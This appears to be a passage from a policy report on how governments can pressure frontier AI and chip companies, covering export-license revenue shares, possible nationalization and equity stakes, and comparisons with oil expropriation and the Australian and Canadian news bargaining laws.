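A court can rule within hours in an emergency, so the choice is less stark than it appears in the table. A law could let the government stop a model for, say, ten days and then require a judge's approval to continue. Officials could act on an urgent warning like Amazon's, and a company would know how long it might have to wait. But President Trump has dismissed calls to regulate AI as a "hoax", and without a new law the Commerce Department can use the same letter again.

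### Licenses for a share of the sales

A government can also make money from export licenses. In 2025 the Trump administration asked the chip makers Nvidia and AMD for part of their revenue from China in return for permission to sell there. Export controls suit chips better than models, because a chip has to cross a border to reach a foreign buyer.

Nvidia designed its H20 chip for China to stay within earlier American export limits. In April 2025 the government began requiring a license for it anyway. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell and supplies it had already committed to buy. This was close to a textbook hold-up, since the company had invested to suit one set of rules and then faced another. In August Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales to China. He said he had asked for 20 percent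 and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had talked him down. AMD accepted the same terms for its MI308 chip.

The government's 15 percent was less than an even split would suggest. Suppose Nvidia keeps 50 cents of each dollar of these sales after paying to make the chips, and has no other buyers for them. If the government gained nothing from the sales themselves, an even split would give it 25 cents. If it valued the sales at 20 cents per dollar, an even split would give it 15 cents, because each side would then gain 35 cents. Lutnick gave a reason for valuing the sales in July 2025, when he argued that selling China less advanced chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology.

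Critics in both parties thought the government should not sell export licenses. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, warned that the payments would give the government an incentive to license sales it should refuse. Payment does nothing to reduce the harm from a chip that would help China's military, and there is no security reason to require a license for a chip that wouldn't.

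The payments were also legally doubtful. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and in 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a port charge on exporters because it was based on the value of their goods. The 2018 Act also forbids charging a fee for considering a license application. The administration could argue that the companies had agreed to pay, but a company that needs a license cannot easily refuse. Such a company is also unlikely to sue over a deal that lets it sell, and others may struggle to show a court that the payments harmed them.

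In December 2025 Trump allowed sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 percent. This time the administration used an import tariff, a kind of tax the Constitution allows. The chips are made in Taiwan, and from January 2026 they had to pass through the United States for testing before going to China, so the government could charge the 25 percent as they entered. A critic could still call this an export tax in disguise, because the tariff exempts chips that stay in the country for uses such as American data centers.

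At first the government collected very little, if anything. In August 2025 Nvidia told investors that officials expected 15 percent or more of its H20 revenue but had published no rule requiring it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20 chips in the three months to October, so a 15 percent share would have been about $7.5 million. AMD reported about $390 million in sales of its MI308 to China in the last quarter of 2025, 15 percent of which is about $58 million. It is unclear whether either company paid. As of late February 2026, Nvidia had earned nothing from selling the H200 to China.

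Sales were low mainly because China did not want the chips on these terms. Its regulators questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in the H20 and discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. Washington and Nvidia had agreed on how to divide the revenue before they knew whether Beijing would allow the sales.

### China considers licenses of its own

Beijing may also restrict exports of its own AI models. The Ministry of Commerce led the Chinese talks mentioned earlier, which also included the start-up Z.ai. The Decoder, citing Reuters, reports that the limits under discussion would cover unreleased models. Officials also considered tightening controls on who may fund Chinese AI start-ups and making the theft or transfer of protected AI technology an offense under the national security law. The rules might cover only future models, and officials had not decided whether or when to adopt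 them.

A panel of Chinese experts had already proposed a system with three levels. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to register them, while more advanced technology would need a security review. The most sensitive models would stay unreleased or be available only inside China. The panel met in May, before Lutnick's letter, although The Decoder describes China as following an American precedent. The June order may have strengthened the already existing case for restrictions.

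A Chinese limit would weaken the fallback that open Chinese models now give European ministries in a dispute with an American developer. The copies the ministries already run would gradually fall behind newer models, and American developers would face less competition for European customers. Washington would also gain leverage, because a cutoff like the one in June would leave foreign customers with fewer alternatives.

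## Nationalization and government ownership stakes

Export licenses and procurement bans leave a company's owners in control. A government can also become an owner, or take over a company's operations without buying it. By December 2026, President Trump had talked publicly about taking stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, but none of the three had announced such a deal.

### Income, votes, information and command

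Ownership can give a state a share of the company's profits, votes at shareholder meetings, information about what the company is doing, and the power to direct its managers. A government can get some of these without the others.

| Form | Income | Votes | Information | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full takeover | All profits and losses | All | Everything | Full |
| Control without ownership | None | None | Whatever officials demand under the law | Over the decisions the law covers |
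| Golden share | None | A veto over listed decisions | Notice of those decisions | Can stop some things but not start them |
| Minority stake | A share of dividends and gains | In proportion, unless given up | What other shareholders get, or more with a board seat | None, formally |

In April 2025, the British government took control of British Steel's Scunthorpe plant without taking ownership. The company's Chinese owner planned to close the blast furnaces there, so Parliament passed a law in a single day that let ministers direct the plant. The US government could gain similar control over an AI company by combining export orders with compulsory supply.

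In 2025 the US government got a golden share in U.S. Steel as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. The share lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh. In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that U.S. Steel had dropped a plan to stop processing steel at an Illinois plant after Commerce Secretary Lutnick warned that the government would use its veto. A golden share in an AI developer could let officials block a release or a sale of the company, but they couldn't use it to make the company build anything. Business professor Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* mentions proposals for a golden share that would work only when public safety is threatened, and for nonvoting shares that would pay AI profits to citizens.

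The Intel stake is nearly the reverse of a golden share because, on paper, it gives the government income but almost no control. The government owns about 10 percent of the company, has no board seat, and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

### Taking over an American company

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Eight weeks later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no power to do so. In 1947, Congress had considered giving presidents the power to make such seizures and decided against it. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a concurring opinion that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. Truman returned the mills and the workers went on strike.

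A president who seized an AI company without a new law would probably lose in court, as Truman did after seizing the steel mills in 1952. But the Supreme Court took about eight weeks to end that seizure. That is a long time in AI, and officials could copy the model weights on the first day. Returning the company would not fully restore the secrecy of its weights.

A law authorizing a takeover would strengthen the government's position. President Wilson took over the railroads in December 1917 under a wartime statute, and the government ran them until 1920. The owners kept their shares and received rent, which Congress based on the railroads' average operating income over three earlier years. A similar law for AI would cost the government little, because frontier companies have lost money for most of their short histories. Their owners would argue in court that rent based on past income ignores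 expected future profits, which make up nearly all of what investors are paying for.

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, which usually means the market price. Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion at the close of its first day of trading on November 19, 2026, or $1.8 trillion counting shares it may still have to issue, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The larger figure is about a third of what the federal government collects in a year. The government could borrow the money, and owning Anthropic would offset the debt as long as the company kept its value.

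Whether nationalization would work depends on the staff, because the government cannot force engineers to work. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reports that the listing made thousands of Anthropic employees millionaires, which makes it easier for them to resign. Some would stay for patriotic reasons or because they held stock they could not yet sell. Congress could also let the company keep paying high salaries, as it does with the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company whose chief executive earns far more than the president.

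Suppose the government pays $1.75 trillion for a company and resignations then destroy a third of its value. The company is now worth about $1.17 trillion, so the takeover makes sense only if control is worth more than $580 billion to the government. Courts base compensation on the owner's loss, not the government's gain, so the resignations would not reduce the bill. If the government had to pay only half the market price, it would come out about $290 billion ahead even if it put no value on control. The credibility of the threat therefore depends heavily on the price.

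Porcaro's cheaper route, described earlier, is to seize only the special shares that control Anthropic. The founders' Class F share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters and no claim on profits, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic closes its first session at $97.17*. A court would therefore have to price the votes alone. The government would say that they are worth little without a claim on profits. The founders could reply that buyers often pay about 30 percent above the market price to control a listed company, which would be $390 billion on Anthropic's $1.3 trillion value.

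An export order or a procurement ban could also make a later takeover cheaper by reducing the company's market value. When setting compensation, courts try to ignore price falls caused by the taking itself, but it would be hard to prove that an earlier order with its own justification had been a step toward seizure.

Congress could avoid paying compensation by using a tax. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. Townhall's *Bernie Sanders Says the Socialist Part Out Loud* (2026), a hostile article on a conservative site, quotes his explanation. The shares would go into a federal fund, and the government would get votes and "an equal representation on each company's board", which it could use to block decisions that hurt citizens. Sanders took the idea from the law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz.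 According to the Washington Free Beacon's *Bernie Sanders Proposes To Seize Half-Ownership of Large AI Firms* (2026), they set no rate but argued that it should be high enough to give the public an adequate voice and compensate injured workers and creators, while only "minimally" crowding out private investment. A 50 percent rate would be hard to reconcile with the last condition.

Owners could argue that such a tax amounts to a taking, or that it is a direct tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. The political obstacles are probably larger. Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, but Trump could veto the bill until January 2029. Deutscher reports that Trump said in June that on economics he and Sanders "aren't that far apart", although a government stake of a tenth of Intel is much smaller than a stake of half of an industry.

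### Governments with fewer limits

Some democracies can nationalize companies faster than the United States and pay less for them. In February 2008 the British government announced that it would nationalize Northern Rock, a failing bank, and Parliament passed the necessary law within a week. An independent valuer later decided that the shares had been worth nothing without state support, and the shareholders lost their case at the European Court of Human Rights. A British AI company would have less protection from nationalization than an American one, though a valuer could hardly decide that a healthy company's shares were worth nothing.

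Authoritarian governments can often get control without a formal seizure. In 2021 a Chinese state-backed fund bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main domestic subsidiary and named one of its directors. After the invasion of Ukraine, Russia required foreign owners who wanted to leave to sell at a discount of at least half. The Dutch parent of the internet company Yandex sold its Russian business in 2024 for about $5 billion. The company had been worth around $30 billion in 2021, though the war and sanctions account for much of the drop in value.

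By the calculation above, a takeover threat from such a government is much more credible, because it would pay less compensation and courts would constrain it less. But founders and investors anticipate this, and some leave before they have anything worth taking. The legal limits on the US government weaken its threat, but they are also one reason the companies are in the United States.

### How Washington got its Intel shares

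The Trump administration has usually acquired its stakes by agreement, without asking Congress. CBS News contrasts this with 2008, when the government took shares in hundreds of banks under a program that Congress had approved. When a company consents, there is no seizure for a court to strike down.

In August 2025 Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his past ties to China. Days later he announced that Tan had agreed to give the government a stake in Intel. The government paid $8.9 billion, of which $5.7 billion was unpaid grants already awarded to Intel under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support chip making. The other $3.2 billion came from a program for secure military chips, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026).

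A shareholder lawsuit has made some of Intel's board materials public. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) reports that, according to these materials, a Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's chief financial officer not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The officer was also advised that "rejection will have consequences", and the board was to consider the benefits of having a friend in the administration, including help with customers. The materials are a secondhand account of what the lawyer said, and the full meeting notes are still sealed at Intel's request.

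If the account is accurate, Intel was in a very weak position. Withholding the grants would have saved the government money, while Intel needed the cash for factories it was already building. Under the formula for threats, the advantage goes to the side that would lose less if the threat were carried out, and the government would have lost almost nothing. The deal did free Intel from some conditions attached to earlier grants, such as a claim on its profits, so shareholders got something in return for giving up a tenth of the company.

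The shareholders have also done well since. The government's stake was worth $36 billion in April 2026, a paper gain of $27 billion, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*, citing Bloomberg. A rising share price makes it harder for shareholders to complain, but it doesn't show that the stake helped. Demand for chips was rising anyway, and without the deal the old shareholders would also have owned the government's tenth.

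AI companies have little legal protection if a government demands a stake in them. In 2008 the Federal Reserve demanded almost 80 percent of the insurer AIG in return for a rescue loan. When shareholders sued, a judge ruled in 2015 that the Federal Reserve had no authority to ask for the shares, but awarded no damages because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan. An appeals court threw out the case two years later, holding that the claim belonged to AIG rather than to its shareholders. That leaves the decision to sue with a company's board, which has little reason to challenge a deal it has just accepted.

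Nvidia would be different because it has no comparable grants for the government to convert. In a television interview on November 23, 2026, Trump said he would have loved to take a stake but did not want to get sued, then added that it was "probably not too late". Primack thinks the government's leverage comes through Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had just got his job back with the White House's help after a scandal. New directors are likely to be loyal to Huang, and Primack thinks that would make them loyal to Trump. The government also decides on Nvidia's export licenses, which makes even a polite request for shares hard to refuse.

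### Five percent of OpenAI

OpenAI itself appears to have raised the subject of a stake. In April 2026 it published a policy paper proposing a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI companies and could pay the returns to American households. In June CNBC reported that White House officials had spent more than a year discussing with Altman a plan for OpenAI to donate shares. According to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026), Trump described a concept in which "pieces could be given to the American public", and named OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI.

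In July, the Financial Times reported that Altman had floated the idea of each leading developer giving the US government a 5 percent stake, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026). On September 28, TIME asked Trump whether he would nationalize the frontier labs, and he said no. Asked why the government didn't take shares in them, as it had in Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (both answers in Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

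Anthropic seems to have stayed out of talks about a government stake. According to some reports in June, officials held preliminary talks with both companies, but Tech Times wrote that Anthropic was "sitting it out", and in July the company and the administration both denied having discussed a stake. An informal conversation in June could be consistent with that denial, depending on what counts as discussing a stake.

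A 5 percent government stake in OpenAI would be worth about $70 billion on paper at the roughly $1.4 trillion valuation the company was reportedly seeking in the autumn. The government could not collect that sum quickly, because selling so many shares at once would push the price down. If it kept the shares, it would earn money only when the company paid dividends, which fast-growing technology companies rarely pay.

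The government already collects 21 percent of the company's profits through the corporate income tax. That leaves shareholders 79 cents of every dollar of profit, and a 5 percent owner's share of that is just under 4 cents. The tax therefore brings in more than five times as much as the stake, and a 5 percent stake is roughly like raising one company's tax rate from 21 to 25 percent.

Suppose OpenAI reaches its projected $70 billion in yearly revenue and earns the 11 percent adjusted operating margin that Mowshowitz gives for Anthropic. Its profit would be $7.7 billion, of which the government would receive about $1.6 billion in tax and about $0.3 billion from its 5 percent share of the rest. At that rate, the tax would take 43 years to raise $70 billion, the value of a 5 percent stake if the company is worth $1.4 trillion. Investors who value it that highly must expect profits to grow enormously.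 If profits reached $100 billion a year, the tax would bring in $21 billion and the stake $4 billion.

The corporate tax and an ownership stake also carry different risks. A company can reduce its taxable profit with deductions for research, stock pay and past losses, or by reporting profits abroad, so it may pay well below 21 percent for years. A shareholder's claim is harder to avoid, but if a competitor overtook OpenAI, the stake could lose most of its value, while the Treasury would still collect tax from the competitor.

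If OpenAI donated the shares, its existing shareholders would bear the loss. It would issue about 5.3 new shares for every 100 that exist, leaving an employee who had $1 million in stock with $950,000. The charity that controls OpenAI would also lose. It held about 26 percent after the 2025 restructuring, and at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, a stake that size would lose about $18 billion, though later funding rounds have diluted the charity's stake. If the government paid the full price in cash, existing shareholders would lose nothing, because the company would hold the extra money. Intel's shareholders were somewhere in between, because the company got cash it had already been counting on.

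### Does an offered stake buy protection?

A company might give away $70 billion of its shareholders' money to prevent something worse. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI developers may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit.

Giving up a 5 percent stake to avoid a law like Sanders's, which would take 50 percent, pays off if it makes the law at least ten percentage points less likely. But the chance of such a law may already be below ten percent, because the president opposes regulation and will be in office until 2029. The stake looks far too expensive as insurance against another order like the one in June 2026, which probably cost Anthropic about $160 million in sales. Even if a similar order also took 1 percent, or $14 billion, off OpenAI's value, the stake would have to prevent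 five such orders to break even.

It is also unclear why owning 5 percent of a company would make a government treat it more gently. An order that reduces the company's profit by a dollar already costs the Treasury up to 21 cents in tax, and the stake adds only 4 cents to that loss. The protection would have to come from goodwill, or from a president's wish to announce investment gains. Trump claimed in the TIME interview that the Intel stake had made the country about $60 billion, and he would presumably not want to be responsible for a fall in its value.

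But this goodwill doesn't last, because a president cannot bind his successor and a company that has given shares once has shown that it can be made to do so. Nvidia agreed in 2025 to give the government part of its China revenue, and a year later officials were discussing a stake. OpenAI had been discussing its offer for a year when the government asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Anthropic, which had offered no shares, received an order with criminal penalties. But Anthropic had first refused to withdraw its model, while OpenAI complied with the request, so the stake talks may not explain the difference.

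Altman has reportedly suggested that every leading developer give the government 5 percent of its shares. This would keep OpenAI's employees from losing out relative to those of its competitors, as they would if OpenAI alone donated shares. The suggestion also puts pressure on any developer that declines. A government that owned part of OpenAI and none of Anthropic would have a small financial reason to favor OpenAI in the next dispute.

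Anthropic can afford to decline a government stake. It had $131 billion on hand when it filed for its listing, according to Mowshowitz, and the listing raised about $79 billion more. It also has many new shareholders, including ordinary savers, who would notice a government taking 5 percent of their stock. A company that needs federal money for its data centers would find it harder to refuse, and this difference in funding may affect the outcome more than either company's views on public ownership.

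### Arguments for and against public ownership

Some people expect the state to take charge of frontier AI for national security reasons. *AI anxiety and the 3+ confusions of Bernie Sanders*, from Faster, Please!, describes a widely read 2024 analysis by Leopold Aschenbrenner, an investor and former OpenAI researcher. He imagined the US government bringing AI labs and large cloud companies into a consortium under its control as superintelligence approached, with the companies joining voluntarily. How voluntary this would be depends on what would happen to a company that refused, and the Intel board's experience suggests that a government request can be hard to distinguish from an order.

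Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, predicted in September 2026 that frontier AI companies would end up asking to be nationalized, because the harm their technology could do is so great that only the government could cover the liability. When a television host asked how a company would describe such a risk in the prospectus for a stock listing, he doubted that there would be one. Anthropic published its prospectus within weeks and then completed the largest stock market debut on record, so investors were willing to bear the risk, or at least to ignore it. OpenAI has not yet listed its shares.

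Karp's argument has a weakness regardless of the listing. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, so the losses from a catastrophe beyond a company's means would fall on the victims and the state whether or not the state owned the company. The government could cover extreme losses without owning anything, as it has for nuclear power since 1957 through a law that limits operators' liability and makes them insure one another. Karp also has a commercial interest. TechRadar's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp reckons OpenAI will never IPO* points out that Palantir sells software to companies that want to keep their data in-house, and that he has urged businesses to rely less on the frontier labs.

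In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. He cites an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 percent. He reads the thresholds in Anthropic's draft bill as permission for a model to kill or seriously injure up to 50 people. That reading goes too far, because a threshold for emergency shutdowns doesn't excuse a company from liability for smaller harms. But he has a fair point that people who believe the danger is that large have trouble explaining why private companies should be the ones to take the risk.

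Nationalization would give the technology to the same government that tried to remove Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. If the government had owned the company, it could have removed those limits without an ultimatum. The safety case for nationalization depends on officials being more careful than the companies. In 2026 they were more careful in the June jailbreak dispute but less careful in the Pentagon dispute.

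Adam Thierer also objects to partial ownership. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he calls equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships "soft" nationalization, as opposed to "hard" nationalization, or full state ownership. He argues that under both, officials would choose which companies and technical approaches to support, even though competition is how people find out which ones work. He prefers broad taxes and general rules. The tax calculation supports him on income, since a slightly higher tax rate would raise as much as a 5 percent stake. The tax would also apply to every company and give officials no reason to favor one of them.

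*No One Can Control the Future* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, compares the fear of AI companies with the fear of Facebook ten years ago. Politicians thought Facebook's dominance would last unless the government intervened, but teenagers went elsewhere. If AI companies fade just as quickly, the public would own half of a declining business. A fund with shares in all of them would be better protected because it would own part of whichever company won, unless the winner was new or foreign.

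Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, also opposes public ownership. Asked in September whether the government should take stakes in the AI companies, he said "I hope not" and that he didn't want the government "to get in the middle", BOL News reports. He would rather enforce existing laws when a product causes harm. That fits his role, because an official who can exclude a company from defense work can already press his demands without having to answer for the company's losses or persuade its engineers to stay.

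Kim's comparison with the Tennessee Valley Authority suggests that a government could build its own data centers and train its own models instead of seizing a company's. In 1921 Henry Ford offered to buy the government's factories at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, and lease the dam there. Congress turned him down, and the government later ran the site itself as part of the Authority, a public power company. Having its own models would improve a government's fallback in every later negotiation, even if they were not quite as good as the best private ones. But the government would have to hire some of the same engineers that a nationalized company would struggle to keep.

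## Evidence from oil, forests and news platforms

No government has yet seized a frontier AI company, so there are no cases to show how often this would happen or how companies would prepare for it. Governments have been taking over oil fields for about a century, so the oil industry has many such cases. The best comparison for threats by companies is a pair of disputes over news in Australia and Canada, where Google and Facebook's owner, Meta, faced similar laws and responded differently.

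### The obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described the "obsolescing bargain" that foreign mining and oil companies often faced. At first the host country needs the company's money and skill, and nobody knows what is in the ground, so the government offers generous terms. Once the oil flows, the risk has gone and the company can't move its wells, so the government asks for more and usually gets it.

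Suppose an oil field earns $500 million a year and costs $100 million a year to run, and drilling its wells costs the equivalent of $200 million a year over their life. The company will drill only if it expects to keep at least $300 million a year, so the government can take at most $200 million. Once the wells exist, the company will go on pumping as long as it keeps a little over $100 million, so the government can take almost $400 million.

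Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, used data on 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries to test whether manufacturers also lose bargaining power once they have built their factories. Relative bargaining power explained the terms that companies got, as it does in mining and oil, but the loss of power was not inevitable. Governments gained power where the technology was mature and the subsidiary worked largely on its own. Where technology kept changing and companies spread their production over many countries, companies lost power slowly and could even gain it.

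Frontier AI is more like those fast-changing industries than mining. A Gulf state that seized an American developer's data center would get chips and perhaps a copy of a model, but not the next model. The US government is in a stronger position than the governments Kobrin studied, which dealt with foreign companies that did their research elsewhere. The leading Western AI laboratories are in the United States, so an American takeover could take control of the research as well as the buildings, although the researchers could still resign.

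### When governments nationalize oil

Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011), in *Determinants of Expropriation in the Oil Sector*, studied oil nationalizations worldwide from 1960 to 2006 and found that governments were more likely to nationalize when oil prices were high and when political institutions were weak.

Nationalization is puzzling when a state company would run an oil field less well than its foreign owner, because both sides would do better with a high tax and no seizure. Guriev and colleagues argue that the two sides fail to reach this deal because the government cannot commit not to expropriate and the company cannot commit to pay high taxes.

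For example, an oil field might bring in $100 million a month under the company and $70 million under the state. Seizing it also costs the government $30 million a month in lawsuits and lost foreign investment, which leaves $40 million. If the government can collect $50 million in tax, it leaves the company alone. If the oil price then doubles, the field would bring in $140 million under the state, or $110 million after the costs of seizure. If the company will pay no more than $90 million before it starts hiding revenue, the government takes the field, even though the company would have brought in $60 million a month more.

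On VoxEU, the same economists write that the result on institutions holds whether they measure institutions by the limits on a country's executive or by its level of democracy. It also holds when they compare each country only with itself in other years, so lasting differences between countries, such as geology or colonial history, cannot explain it. The finding on prices is harder to separate from the history of the 1970s, when many of the nationalizations took place, because prices rose sharply in the same decade that many recently independent states were asserting control over their resources.

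Valuations above $1 trillion are the closest equivalent in AI to a high oil price. They make the leading developers tempting targets for seizure, though less tempting than an oil field during a boom, because a government that seizes the field collects the profits at once, whereas most of an AI company's value lies in profits it has yet to earn. Strong courts and legislatures make seizure less likely in the United States, but seizure also becomes more likely within a country when such limits weaken, so investors should watch for changes in them as well as their current strength.

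### Does fear of seizure speed up extraction?

In 1975 the economist Ngo Van Long showed that fear of nationalization gives a company a reason to extract its oil sooner. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a dollar of profit postponed for a year is worth 95 cents today. If there is also a 10 percent chance that the government takes the field during that year, the dollar is worth only 86 cents. According to *Ownership risk and the use of common-pool natural resources* (Laurent-Lucchetti and Santugini, 2012), this view has been the conventional wisdom ever since, but the evidence for it is mixed.

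Much of that evidence comes from *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources* (Bohn and Deacon, 1997). The paper accepts Long's reasoning but points out that a company needs pumps, pipelines and wells before it can extract oil, and that the government might take those too. An owner who fears seizure therefore pumps faster with existing equipment but buys less new equipment. The net effect depends on how much capital the work requires. Insecure owners should cut forests sooner, because logging takes mostly labor, but they might extract oil more slowly, because it takes a lot of capital.

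Bohn and Deacon built an index of ownership security from countries' investment rates. They estimated how much a country's investment rate depends on its type of government and on how often it has revolutions, purges, political assassinations, guerrilla wars and constitutional changes, after controlling for income, schooling and trade. The index is the part of investment that these political factors explain. They then tested whether it predicted what happened to oil and forests. To account for geology, they estimated how much oil a country had from the share of its wells that were successful.

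The table shows the changes associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the index. An increase of that size is slightly larger than the estimated gap between a parliamentary democracy and a presidential one with the same record of upheaval.

| What they measured | Observations | Change with more secure ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in the whole economy | 3,225 country-years | 4.3 percentage points more of national output |
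| Oil wells drilled per year | 643 country-years | 46% more |
| Oil extracted, as a share of reserves | 687 country-years | 25% more |
| Change in forest area, 1980 to 1985 | 71 countries | 2.3 percentage points better |

Countries with insecure ownership lost more trees, which fits the old view, but the evidence from oil contradicts it. The published version, Deacon and Bohn (2000), also reports a large and significant effect on both forests and oil.

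The oil results come almost entirely from differences between countries. When Bohn and Deacon compare each country only with itself over time, the effect is no longer significant, because the index barely changes within most countries. Some other difference between secure and insecure countries could therefore explain part of the effect. In separate estimates for 25 countries, the index had a significant effect in seven. In four of them, extraction was faster when ownership was more secure. In Iran, Iraq and Oman, it was faster when ownership was less secure, as Long predicted. Ownership security in those three was very low on average and varied a lot, which may explain why companies there hurried to pump what they could.

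Different kinds of risk may also have different effects. Extraction was faster in countries where assassinations and guerrilla warfare were common, but slower under monarchies than under democracies. Bohn and Deacon suggest that political violence mainly threatens the oil reserves, while the type of government is a better guide to the risk to equipment, though they acknowledge that other explanations are possible.

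Laurent-Lucchetti and Santugini offer another reason for the mixed evidence. They model companies that draw on the same stock without knowing which of them the government will expel. Each has a reason to take its share early, but a company that survives would have fewer competitors later, which is probably a reason to leave something in the ground. AI developers compete for the same customers, so the threat of a ban on any one of them could have either effect on the others.

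### Oil or timber?

A frontier developer has to pay for its computing power before it has anything to sell, which makes AI more like oil than timber. A threat of takeover lowers the expected income from data centers much more than from models. By a rough calculation, a 10 percent annual risk of takeover cuts expected income by 10 percent for a model that earns all its money within a year, 26 percent for chips that earn evenly over five years, and 60 percent for a building with a power supply that earns evenly over 20 years.

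A finished but unreleased model is more like standing timber, because selling it takes little further investment. But its owner already has a strong reason to hurry if models lose half their value every six months. Waiting a year would then lose 75 percent of the model's value, and a 10 percent risk of seizure would raise the expected loss to 77.5 percent. For an owner of oil who pays 5 percent interest, the same risk raises the loss from about 5 percent to 14 percent. Fear of seizure would therefore give an oil company a much stronger new reason to hurry than it would give an AI company. It would probably affect AI mainly by slowing construction, with slightly earlier releases in the meantime.

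The oil comparison fits less well when a developer rents its computing power. If the government took over Anthropic, Amazon would still own its data centers, so it would have less reason to stop building them. It would still have to worry that the new managers might buy less computing power. Bohn and Deacon also assume that an owner's investment does not change the risk of seizure. If greater capability made a company harder to seize, fear of seizure would speed up building, as in the earlier takeover example.

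### Two companies in Australia

Australia's News Media Bargaining Code of 2021 allowed the treasurer to designate a platform, which would then have to bargain with publishers over payment for news. If the two sides could not agree, an arbitrator would choose between their final offers. In January 2021, while Parliament was considering the law, Google said it might have to withdraw its search engine from Australia. Microsoft soon offered Bing as a replacement. Google stayed and signed deals with publishers. In an open letter that UTS (2024) quotes, Google said it would pay through a product called News Showcase "instead of requiring payment for links".

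Facebook carried out its threat in February 2021, blocking news in Australia along with the pages of some health departments and emergency services. It restored news about a week later, after the government agreed that the treasurer would have to consider a platform's existing deals before designating it. Facebook then signed deals too. The treasurer never designated either company, so the threat of arbitration led to deals without anyone using arbitration. The Greek Herald's *Independent and ethnic media in Australia face uncertainty* puts the payments at more than A$600 million over three years.

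The payments shrank as the threat weakened. Facebook's owner, now called Meta, had already shown in Canada that it could operate without news, and in 2024 it refused to renew its deals. Capital Brief reports that Google renewed several of its deals for only a year at a time, in some cases on much worse terms for the publishers, while the government was slow to produce a replacement for the code.

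### A longer block in Canada

Canada's Online News Act became law in June 2023, and Meta began blocking news there that August. Google also planned to remove Canadian news links but dropped the plan at the last minute (Robertson 2023, *Google agrees to pay publishers in Canada*). It agreed to pay C$100 million a year in return for an exemption. Officials had estimated that the law would cost Google about C$172 million a year and Meta about C$62 million, so publishers got less than half of what the government had expected.

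The two companies probably chose differently because news matters more to one of them. A search engine that can't find the news is less useful, and its users can switch to a competitor. Meta said that news made up less than 3 percent of what people saw in their Facebook feeds. Meta's threat to block news was credible because the company would lose little by carrying it out.

Data from two companies that track internet use showed little change in how much Canadians used Facebook in the first weeks of Meta's news block. After a year, the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, estimated that news outlets had lost about 85 percent of their engagement (such as likes, comments and shares) on Facebook and Instagram, and that about 30 percent of local outlets had stopped posting on social media. Some news still circulated as screenshots.

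Under the formula for threats, such lopsided losses should have moved the bargain toward Meta. They did so slowly, perhaps because the government did the bargaining while publishers bore most of the losses. The block has lasted more than three years. In November 2026, CityNews' *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (2026) cited a Politico report that the two sides had nearly reached a deal before trade talks between Canada and the United States collapsed in August. Meta would have restored news, sought commercial deals with publishers and paid for two positions at the Canadian Journalism Collective, and Canada would have exempted Meta from the Act.

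That would cost Meta much less than the C$62 million a year that officials once expected, unless the commercial deals were large. The culture minister, Marc Miller, calls the talks confidential. He has also said that the Act and a related law on streaming "haven't worked in the time frame we hoped they would", according to howardalaw's media-policy blog post *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (2026). Unifor, a large Canadian union, asks him not to grant the exemption in its letter *Standing up for the Online News Act* (2026).

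### A law that leaving does not avoid

Australia responded by changing what happens to a platform that refuses to deal. The old code let a company escape payment by removing news. The News Bargaining Incentive, which Parliament passed in August 2026, charges large search and social media companies 2.5 percent of their Australian advertising revenue unless they have deals with at least eight publishers. The charge applies whether or not they carry news (Stan, 2026, *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*). A company that refuses to deal can avoid it only by giving up its Australian advertising business, which makes sense only if its profit margin there is below 2.5 percent. A charge on local revenue almost never makes leaving worthwhile, whereas a fine on worldwide turnover, like the EU's, can do so for a company with few local sales.

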